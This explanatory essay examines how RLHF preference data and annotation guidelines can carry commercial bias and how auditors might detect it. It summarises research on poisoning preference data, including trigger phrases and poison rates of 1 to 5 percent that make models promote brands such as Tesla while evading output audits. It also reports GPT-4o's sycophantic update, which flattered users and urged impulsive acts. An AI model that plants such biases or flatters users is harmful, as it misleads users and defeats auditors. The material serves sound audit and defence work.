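# Independent auditing of RLHF preference data and annotation guidelines for commercial bias

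## How preference data and guidelines shape a chatbot, and how commercial interests could enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people, or models used in their place, judged better. It did much to turn programs that only continued a text into chatbots that answer questions, and it remains one of the main stages in building them. RLHF relies on preference data, which are records of a prompt, two or more answers, and a label that marks the preferred one. The people who supply the labels, called annotators, are usually paid and follow annotation guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a better answer. Many of them work through data vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their judgements to model developers.

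Chatbots also advise people on what to buy, which software to install and which firm to trust. A developer, an advertiser or a business partner may gain from that advice, and could influence it through preference labels and annotation guidelines, among other routes. A user could not detect this influence from a single answer, but a third-party audit might. In such an audit, a body independent of the developer and its vendors carries out an examination against stated criteria. How much it can detect depends on how labels affect the chatbot's behaviour and on what the developer lets the auditor see.

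### From one comparison to a tuned chatbot

Most later RLHF methods derive from the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. It first trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate example answers that the contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts, and then had the contractors compare answers.

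Wu and Bao (2025) discuss paid recommendations in *Advertising in AI systems* using the example of a user who asks for the best running shoes under $100. In response to such a request, the model writes several answers. Answer A compares three shoes and gives their prices, while answer B names one shoe and praises it. An annotator reads both and, using the guidelines, marks A as better. (InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 such pairs.) Some labelling tools also collect notes or the strength of the preference, but developers commonly keep only which answer won, discarding the annotator's reason.

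The developer next trains a reward model on these records. This is usually a copy of the language model with a different last layer, so that it puts out a single number for each answer instead of more text. The standard way to fit it, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

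Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives answer A for this prompt, and r(B) is its score for answer B. P is the probability that a judge picks A over B. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

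This formula can pick up even a small bias. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, 55% of annotators' choices favor the one that names a certain brand. A reward model that fits those choices exactly gives that answer a bonus of about 0.2 points, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Nobody would notice this bias in a handful of records, because annotators often disagree over ordinary matters.

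In the last step, the chatbot answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators take no part in this step, and the prompts carry no human labels. Training favors whatever raises the score, so a small bonus for mentioning a brand counts as much as an equal bonus for accuracy. This kind of training can have a considerable effect. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many.

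Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Bias in the labels still reaches the chatbot, but an auditor has no separate reward model to examine.

AI models now do some of the annotators' work. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model picks the better of two answers using a principle from a written list. Rubrics are more detailed checklists for a particular prompt, often written by a language model, which an AI judge uses to score each answer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback is consistent but biased, and he cites findings that language models favour their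 own answers over those of other models. For an audit, the principles, the rubrics and the choice of judge therefore matter in the same way as the guidelines for human annotators.

### What counts as commercial bias

Commercial bias is a systematic tilt in a chatbot's answers that favours the financial interest of the developer, an advertiser or a partner, and that the user's interest does not explain. An auditor needs many answers to detect it, because a single odd recommendation is not systematic. The auditor also needs some standard for what a disinterested answer would be, since a chatbot that keeps recommending a partner's shoe because the shoe is good and cheap is not biased.

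The definition deliberately leaves out intention, so a company can be responsible for a bias it did not plan. An auditor who shows that answers favour a product needs further evidence to show that preference training caused this, and a different kind of evidence, such as a memo or an instruction, to show that anyone intended it.

### Five routes through preference training

1. The guidelines could contain an instruction that favours a product. Developer and vendor agree on the instructions once they have a contract, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes the results as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. One line would do, for instance that a good answer about office software mentions the developer's own. Annotators who obeyed it would be doing their job properly, so a check for careless labelling would find nothing wrong. On the other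 hand, a written instruction is about the best evidence of intention that an auditor could hope for.

2. Somebody chooses the prompts, the answers and the annotators, and the choice can tilt the data while every label stays honest. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from people trying out OpenAI's own models, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that their procedure fits the chatbot to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their annotators and researchers. The selection of answers is subtler. A preferred answer only has to beat the alternatives on show. If every candidate recommends the same brand of shoe, no annotator can vote against the brand, and whatever it adds to both scores cancels out of r(A) − r(B). A brand preference that the model already had would pass through untouched.

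3. The developer could use a business measure as feedback. Chatbot makers already collect thumbs up and thumbs down, and some show users two answers and ask which is better; whether they train on the results or only compare models with them varies, according to Lambert. Satisfaction of this kind is not yet revenue. A click on a product link is, because digital advertisers commonly pay by the click or the view, as Wu and Bao point out. A developer that treated clicks as the mark of a good answer would be training for clicks, and the guidelines need not mention any brand at all.

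4. A brand preference could happen to accompany good answers. When the more accurate answers also name a certain brand more often, annotators who choose for accuracy end up choosing the brand, and the reward model may credit both, which is the weakness that *Alignment Tampering* (2026) exploited in an experiment with promotional and other biases. Nobody has to intend anything for this to happen.

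5. A vendor or an outsider could insert the bias deliberately, by altering labels or slipping in comparisons that favour a paying client. Vendors stand in the right place for it: they organise the annotators and deliver the labels, typically in weekly batches. Lambert's account documents the position and no such abuse of it. The misconduct he does report is of another sort, vendors that delivered what they had promised only under threat of legal or financial action, and vendors that advertised customers they had never worked for. Here the developer would be a victim, and its own guidelines would look clean.

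These routes leave evidence in different places, and an auditor often cannot distinguish them from the labels alone. A record in which the branded answer won looks the same whether the annotator followed an instruction, chose the better-written answer or took a bribe. An auditor who finds a lopsided dataset therefore also needs the guidelines, the rules for selecting prompts and answers, and some history of who handled the records. Little of this is public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

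### Two sources that an audit of preference data would miss

A chatbot can favour a brand for reasons unrelated to preference data, such as pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Some brands are mentioned more often and more favourably in that text, and the chatbot may reflect this. The closest evidence concerns values rather than brands. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of base model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and traced the differences in their scores back to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and held the source and quantity of the preference data constant. If brand preferences are inherited in the same way, which seems plausible but was not tested, an auditor could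 correctly find no commercial bias in a preference dataset while the chatbot still favoured certain brands.

Commercial influence can also enter after training. A company that runs a chatbot can add instructions to every conversation through a system prompt, which the user normally does not see, or can feed sponsored material to the model along with the question. Wu and Bao sketch how the second method might work. On receiving the question about running shoes, the system fetches ordinary search results and, in parallel, an advertisement that won an auction, and the model writes one answer from both. Neither method requires changing the model. Because ChatGPT carries advertising, the distinction between trained and added influence matters in practice.

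That boundary can fail, though, because users also rate sponsored answers. Wu and Bao warn that a developer who trains on those ratings without marking the sponsored content could turn a temporary advertisement into a lasting bias. Removing the sponsored passages creates another problem, since users' reactions would then refer to content the model can't see, and the model might learn to make things up. So an auditor of preference data would want to know where each answer came from and whether anyone had paid for part of it.

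### Three kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that what an auditor can establish depends heavily on access. Their scheme, slightly simplified, distinguishes three kinds of access.

In Casper and colleagues' terms, an auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and study the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its workings while it answers, and can train it further to see what emerges. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, methods, internal test results and deployment details. Their summary of techniques lists evaluating the data as possible only with outside-the-box access. Full access to the model isn't enough, since the weights contain no legible copy of the comparisons that shaped them.

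Audit reports use different terms for levels of access, so readers should check the definitions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and puts system prompts, logs and stores of retrieved documents in a separate grey-box category. This grouping suits commercial bias quite well, because advertisements would be added in the deployment layer, which the grey-box category covers. An auditor who had every preference record but could not see that layer could not rule them out.

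Audits that rely only on a chatbot's answers have limits. Auditors can't try every possible prompt, so the result depends on the ones they think of, and a developer that knows the test can adjust the chatbot's behaviour on it. Auditors also can't separate the model from any filters or extra text around it. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a fair case that this kind of access is the necessary minimum, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice and works whatever the system's internal design. That seems right for commercial bias, since people act on the answers, which could be biased even if the annotation guidelines are not. However, auditors can't tell from the answers alone which of the routes or sources produced the bias.

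Outsiders mostly see only a chatbot's answers, while the developer's own staff may see everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies have grown more restrictive about their data and models as competition has increased. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits based on deep, secure access to non-public information, with four levels that depend on how far the auditor must take the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception. In an audit of annotation guidelines, such deception could include withholding a second set of guidelines. Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. Their proposal concerns safety and security, and deliberate bias towards an advertiser does not fit neatly into the four kinds of risk they list. They write that developers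 who give auditors access now mostly do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can strongly influence when the audit happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

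## An experiment in which preference training amplified brand promotion

A chatbot can learn to prefer a brand even when every annotator labels its training data honestly. Dongyoon Hahm, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Kimin Lee tested this in *Alignment Tampering*, first with a keyword and then with three real brands.

Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons, and in each of them one answer names a certain brand and the other does not. The branded answer wins 90 times because it is better written. The annotators don't care about the brand at all. Now take a reward model whose only input is whether an answer names the brand. All it can do is give branded answers a bonus, b, so the Bradley-Terry formula reduces to σ(b) = 0.9, and

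b = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If both answers in every pair were equally well written, the branded one would win about 50 times and b would be 0.

A real reward model processes the whole text, so it can also give points for good writing, but this only partly solves the problem. If the bonus for good writing is q and the branded answer is better written in every pair, the records determine only the sum, q + b = 2.2. A reward model that gives all 2.2 points for the writing fits the records exactly as well as one that gives them all for the brand. To tell the two apart, the developer needs pairs in which the plain answer is better written or both answers are equally well written. Regression tests on preference datasets depend on pairs like these.

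Training on the score then changes what the chatbot writes, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates by how much. The paper is about chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, but the first half of its mathematics applies to any trait. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. With β = 1 and other things equal, a score bonus of ln 9 multiplies the odds of a branded answer by nine, so a chatbot that named the brand in 20% of its answers before training would name it in 69% afterwards. With β = 2 and the same labels, it would name the brand in 95%.

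The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of branded answers before training, so training can't amplify a brand that the model never names. Shapira and colleagues warn that comparing a reward model's average scores for branded and plain answers predicts the direction of the shift only when β is small. Under strong optimisation, a few branded answers with very high scores can raise the brand's share even if branded answers score worse on average.

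### The keyword experiment

*Alignment Tampering* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to link answer quality to the word "AI". When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the trained model tended to write either a good answer that kept using "AI" or a bad answer without it. The bad answers were very bad because the researchers had trained the model on examples that told users to do harmful things. The word has no commercial meaning, but a program can count it easily.

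They then followed the usual steps, taking 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, and having the model write four answers to each. In place of human annotators, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair.

In 41.21% of the pairs, the chosen answer contained the keyword and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.12%. When only one answer had the keyword, that answer was therefore chosen more than 99% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it picked the answer without the keyword in 79.4% of cases, so it did not favor the keyword itself.

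Labels from people gave much the same result. Twenty participants from Prolific, a crowdworking site, each picked the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. Of the resulting pairs, 36.05% favoured the keyword and 1.31% went the other way. The participants' written instructions listed criteria such as accuracy, relevance and harmlessness, and did not mention the keyword. An auditor who read those instructions would have found nothing to object to, and one who checked the labels for carelessness would have found most of them sensible.

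The researchers then used the pairs in three ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and DPO, which trains on the pairs directly, both raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 0.194 to 1.00. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of N answers. With this method, the share rose from 0.20 with one answer to 0.60 with sixteen.

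As the keyword spread, GPT-4.1 increasingly favored the trained model's answers over the starting model's, so a developer who watched only that measure of quality would have thought the training was going well. But the final PPO answers used the keyword so heavily that an attentive reader would notice.

### Tesla, Nike and Coca-Cola

For the commercial test, the researchers built more versions of the model whose good answers promoted Tesla, Nike or Coca-Cola. The labelling procedure stayed the same, and the pairs were as lopsided as before.

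| What the answers mention | Only the chosen answer | Only the rejected answer | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" (the keyword) | 41.21% | 0.12% | 3.12% | 55.55% |
| Tesla | 37.03% | 0.02% | 2.54% | 60.41% |
| Nike | 39.10% | 0.16% | 2.15% | 58.59% |
| Coca-Cola | 38.65% | 0.06% | 2.40% | 58.89% |

With best-of-N sampling, mentions of all three brands became more frequent as N grew. The researchers did not run PPO or DPO on the brands. The keyword results make it likely that those methods would have increased mentions further, but that is an extrapolation.

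The measure was also fairly crude, because any answer containing the brand's name counted as promotion. The prompts came from general conversations, not from people deciding what to buy. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can make a chatbot mention a brand more often. Mentioning Coca-Cola in unrelated conversations hardly helps users, but the experiment does not show that they got worse shopping advice.

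More importantly, the researchers created the link between brand and quality themselves. They write that whether the effect arises in standard training is an open question, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The name "alignment tampering" may also mislead, because it suggests a model that schemes to protect its preferences, which the effect did not require. The model wrote two kinds of answer, and ordinary preference training amplified the brand promotion.

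Such a link is unlikely to arise by accident for a soft drink, since there is no obvious reason why a chatbot's better answers should mention Coca-Cola. It seems more plausible for software. If one company publishes unusually good documentation, a model's best answers about spreadsheets might draw on it and name that company's product. This link would be much weaker than the one in the experiment, so the researchers' tests with weaker links are particularly relevant.

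### Separating the brand from the quality

One of these tests used the keyword again, and the answers containing it were only slightly better than the others. They still won in 22.56% of pairs and lost in 0.66%, and best-of-N raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so a small, consistent advantage counts as much as a large one.

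In a second version, the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good. This time, 5.74% of pairs were in the keyword's favour and 9.21% were against it, and best-of-N did not raise the keyword's share. In the toy calculation, b fell to about −0.5. This control is the best evidence that the link with quality caused the amplification, since the rest of the procedure was the same.

Using a reward model from another source did not solve the problem. Best-of-N sampling with any of four public reward models, none of them trained on the biased pairs, still increased the keyword's share. When two answers had similar content, these models scored the one with the keyword higher in only 13% to 30% of cases, so if anything they were biased against it. The keyword's share rose because the answers containing it were better. A developer could therefore pass an audit of its reward model and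 still end up with a more biased chatbot.

The researchers' own reward model acquired a bias toward the keyword. On pairs with similar content, it gave the keyword answer the higher score in 76.9% of cases, with an average lead of about 0.6 points. But among the answers the altered Qwen model wrote, those with the keyword scored about 8.5 points higher on average. Most of that gap presumably came from differences in quality, and only a small part from the keyword itself. This would explain why replacing the reward model helped so little.

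To test the biased data without the altered model, the researchers used it to train two other models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which quality and the keyword were not linked. At the point in training where quality was highest, the keyword's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Biased preference data can therefore transfer a bias to a clean model, but the effect was much smaller than the rise to 100% in the original experiment.

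An auditor who finds that a dataset favours branded answers therefore needs access to both the annotation guidelines and the model that wrote the answers. The auditor could then check whether the model's branded answers were already better than its unbranded ones before anyone labelled them.

### Detecting the bias and removing it

The researchers also propose a detection method, which relies on the altered model writing two distinct kinds of answer. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 answers and used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content. They then tested whether the answers split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The test flagged 50 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the one the researchers had used to trigger the bias, so the method can also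 provide a clue to what triggers it.

The method is still weak as a practical test. Only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the phrase, and the method missed 44% of the prompts that contained it. It also needs hundreds of answers to each prompt and a reward model to score them, which is more than an auditor with ordinary chat access would have. A public reward model might work, since the four external ones also gave the keyword answers higher scores, but the researchers did not test this. If a brand were only loosely linked to quality, the answers would probably not split into two clear groups.

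The bias was harder to remove than to find. Developers often repeat the RLHF cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model. By the fifth round, this limited use of the keyword, but quality also improved more slowly. The share of pairs in which both answers contained the keyword had risen from 3.12% to 64.52%, and in such pairs the keyword gives neither answer an advantage. An auditor could easily misread this dataset because it looks more balanced than the first one, even though the model that supplied its newest answers used the keyword almost every time.

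Three reward models designed to resist irrelevant cues did not solve the problem either. Under PPO, the keyword's share reached 100% with WARM, which averages several reward models, while answers won over 90% of comparisons with the starting model. The share peaked at 59% with InfoRM, which is meant to discard information unrelated to preference, and at 67% with RRM, which adds training pairs that include answers to other prompts. However, their answers won only 64% and 70% of comparisons, respectively. Under best-of-N, all three increased the keyword's share about as much as an ordinary reward model did.

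The experiment's design partly caused the conflict between less bias and better answers, which *Alignment Tampering* presents as general. The researchers had tied good answers so closely to the keyword that the model had few good answers without it. A commercial chatbot can presumably write a good answer about running shoes without naming a particular brand, so a developer might be able to remove such a bias with much less loss of answer quality.

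### How many records it takes

Over a third of the pairs in these experiments favoured the keyword or brand, far more than a dishonest vendor could expect to add unnoticed. The researchers therefore mixed a small proportion of biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data. When 5% of the pairs favoured the keyword, best-of-N amplified the keyword about as much as it had with the original biased dataset.

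*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had found effects in older models with similar proportions of biased data. It studied an attacker who adds comparisons that favour positive or negative mentions of a target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Shell. The added comparisons made up 1% to 5% of two public datasets. After three rounds of training on best-of-N answers, the attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions showed a rising trend and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Positive mentions were much easier to plant than negative ones. On HH-RLHF, positive mentions of each of the six targets appeared in answers to at least 95% of test prompts.

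Those figures overstate what altered comparisons can do alone, because the attacker's answers were also used in the earlier stage, when the model learns to imitate good examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could reach only the reward model's data would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits the p(1 − p) rule of Shapira and colleagues. It also suggests getting the two sets of data from different sources as a defence. When the researchers rescored the answers with a reward model not trained on the added pairs, it seldom picked answers containing the planted name unless most of the candidates did.

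In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that the preferred answer named a target, attached a trigger phrase to those prompts, and trained 22 models on the result. The effect varied greatly between models. Mentions of Tesla in response to the trigger rose by 77 percentage points in the worst case but by less than 15 points in 18 of the models. In one Llama 2 model, mentions rose by 4 points for Tesla and 95 for Starbucks. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data, so an audit of their outputs that didn't use the phrase would have found nothing.

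Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered preference pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that mentions grew roughly exponentially with it. They take this as a sign that even a minimal amount of altered data can change a model substantially. But their fit for Tesla and Llama 3 8B suggests that a small attack within the tested range would have had little effect on that model, because the curve starts near zero and rises slowly at first. If the logarithms in the fit are natural, it predicts Tesla in about 0.25% of answers when 1% of the pairs are altered, and in about 4.5% when 3% are.

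Theory doesn't settle how much manipulated preference data it takes to bias a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them. It also cites a newer attack that needs fewer changes because the labels to flip are chosen carefully.

Random errors are much less dangerous than a coordinated bias. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and measured the reward margin, the average difference between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. Halving this margin required swapping the labels in 16.3% of the pairs for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and in 32.6% for one with two billion. Both figures are several times the share that was enough to make a model promote a brand in some of the other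 experiments.

The toy calculation helps explain the difference. Random swaps push in every direction and mostly weaken the signal, while brand-favouring pairs all push the same way. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 300 of them involve the brand, and the branded answer wins 270 of those. The bonus is again ln 9, because the other 9,700 pairs contain no evidence about the brand. The bonus depends on how often the brand wins in the pairs that mention it, and an auditor who samples records at random may see very few of these.

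The usual quality check, pairwise accuracy, would reveal neither kind of problem, so an auditor who received only that figure would learn almost nothing about commercial bias. Developers commonly report it as the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. In Best-of-Venom, the clean and altered reward models both scored 71.8% on ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF.

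It also matters which pairs are swapped. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs that were hardest for a clean reward model to separate, the signal nearly disappeared, whereas swapping the easiest 30% left it largely intact. A vendor who wanted to favour a client would have good reason to swap labels on close pairs, where a wrong label looks innocent. Statistical tests could detect random swaps at a rate of 10%, but the auditor had to train several reward models or have a clean one for comparison.

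Asking annotators about their choices might not reveal that a vendor altered their labels. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They noticed in only 9% of those cases, and in 21% they gave reasons that described the substituted answer. The participants were crowdworkers who saw both answers side by side when choosing but only one when explaining. Professional annotators who could still see both might do better. Still, an auditor who suspects altered labels would be safer comparing the delivered files with the labelling software's original logs than relying on annotators' memories.

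## What is known of real guidelines and feedback signals at Meta, Surge AI and OpenAI

Outsiders have learned about companies' real guidelines and feedback signals mostly through leaks and mishaps. In 2025, a leak exposed guidelines for a Meta project, the vendor Surge AI left a list of websites in an open folder, and OpenAI had to explain why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. This material shows business aims and measures very close to the decisions about which answer is better, but none of it shows anyone steering answers towards a brand or an advertiser.

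### Meta's chatbots that write first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents from Alignerr, a data vendor working for Meta. The documents were about Project Omni, which trained chatbots to send users unprompted follow-up messages. The chatbots are characters that anyone can create in Meta's AI Studio. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reprinted an example from the guidelines, in which "The Maestro of Movie Magic" says it hopes the user is having a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers recommendations for the next movie night.

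The guidelines gave a business purpose alongside a benefit to users. According to the wording quoted by Engadget, the project was meant to be useful to people and, in the end, to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), Alignerr's reviewers checked that messages were friendly, relevant and within the rules, one of which was to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them. Alignerr also evaluated the messages with SRT, a tool that Meta had built. None of the reported criteria covers whether a message would bring the user back or whether the user would rather have had no message at all. The retention aim could therefore have shaped the task without appearing in any single judgement.

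BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a TechCrunch report in which Meta confirmed the test. A chatbot may send a follow-up only if the user started a conversation and sent at least five messages within 14 days, and it stops if the user ignores the first one. A spokesperson said the feature lets people explore topics of interest and have "more meaningful conversations". Meta declined to say whether it planned advertisements or sponsored replies in these chatbots.

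The press mostly inferred a profit motive from Meta's revenue forecasts, which are weaker evidence than the guidelines themselves. Engadget cites Meta's prediction that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and up to $1.4 trillion by 2035, and argues that this requires people to keep using the chatbots. But TechCrunch notes that much of that money, perhaps most, would come from companies that host Meta's Llama models and share their revenue. *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reported a more direct link between conversations and income in October 2025. This link makes a returning user more valuable to Meta, but it came three months after the leak and can't show why anyone wrote the Omni guidelines.

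Omni most resembles the case in which commercial interests could enter through an instruction in the guidelines. The leaked file would give an auditor good evidence of a purpose, but almost no evidence that the model changed as a result. For that, the auditor would also need the labels, a record of which model Meta trained on them, and messages from that model before and after. A Meta spokesperson told Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, that contractors "help improve training data quality". The spokesperson was responding to a report on workers hired through Alignerr and another platform, and spoke about contractors in general without mentioning Omni. Some of the rules may not involve training, since ordinary software could count a user's messages and enforce the 14-day limit.

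### Surge AI's list of websites

The same month, Business Insider found a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a vendor whose workers helped tune Anthropic's Claude. Surge had left it in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open, and took it offline after the discovery. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 sites that workers could use when writing prompts and answers, including Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. It also listed more than 50 that they had to avoid, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

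Anthropic told Business Insider that it did not know about the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own. If so, an audit of Anthropic's files would not have found it.

The commercial motive is a guess by Tom's Guide, which suggests that the barred sites posed licensing or copyright problems and points to Reddit's lawsuit accusing Anthropic of misusing its data. This fits Reddit, the two newspapers and Wiley quite well, since all have content to license or protect. It doesn't obviously explain why Surge approved Bloomberg, which also sells its journalism, or barred Stanford while approving Harvard. Tom's Guide reports no payment or partnership behind any entry. An auditor could test the guess by comparing the date of each entry with the dates of lawsuits and licence negotiations, and by asking Surge's staff who chose the sites and why.

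If the guess is right, the company was avoiding legal trouble rather than promoting a partner, but users could still be worse off. A model tuned on answers that draw on Bloomberg and never on the Wall Street Journal might learn to prefer Bloomberg as a source even when the Journal has the better article. The choice of material would then bias the data even if every annotator labeled honestly. It is unknown whether this happened to Claude. Counting the sources in Claude's answers would not settle it, because pretraining and web search also affect which sites a chatbot names.

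Another leak from Surge shows why an auditor should first establish whether anyone used a document. The magazine Inc. obtained safety guidelines that told workers, for example, that a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building but could describe in general terms how intruders get in. Futurism reports Surge's reply that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". It was last updated in July 2024, so the claim about its age is at least debatable. The file alone can't refute the claim that it was only for internal research, and an auditor would need work orders or the labels that annotators produced under those rules to do so.

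### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case is better documented because the company described what went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

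OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) then described the mechanism. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

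A simple weighted sum illustrates how that can happen:

R = w₁ · r(primary) + w₂ · r(thumbs)

R is the total reward for an answer, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the weights add up to 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total when the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the weight. A developer could therefore add a signal that is useful most of the time, keep the old one, and still reverse the ranking of some answers. The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI's posts give neither a formula nor any weights.

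The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users.

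Those A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem. According to OpenAI, they measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These reflect much the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so the model would be expected to do well on them.

OpenAI presents the release as an honest mistake, and considerable evidence supports this. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest failure was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. Any company could make that mistake without thinking about revenue. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days and published an unflattering account of the release.

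Later reporting gives more weight to commercial pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley. A candidate model labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned against it, but management prioritised engagement and approved it.

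The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI's list of A/B measures includes usage patterns, but they conflict on what the testers said. OpenAI's post says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, while the Times reports that the tone team found HH too sycophantic before release. An auditor with the testers' dated notes could probably settle this quickly. Motive is harder to establish, because staff can sincerely take return visits as a sign of quality, and a company that needs growth has less reason to question that. The Decoder reports that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that the pressure continued, but it can't explain a decision made in April.

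The reporting also shows two points at which a business measure could influence a model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went into the training reward, and return visits, according to the Times, helped decide which finished version to release. A developer that trains several candidates and keeps the one that brings the most people back is selecting for return visits, even if no preference record mentions them. An audit limited to the preference data would miss this selection.

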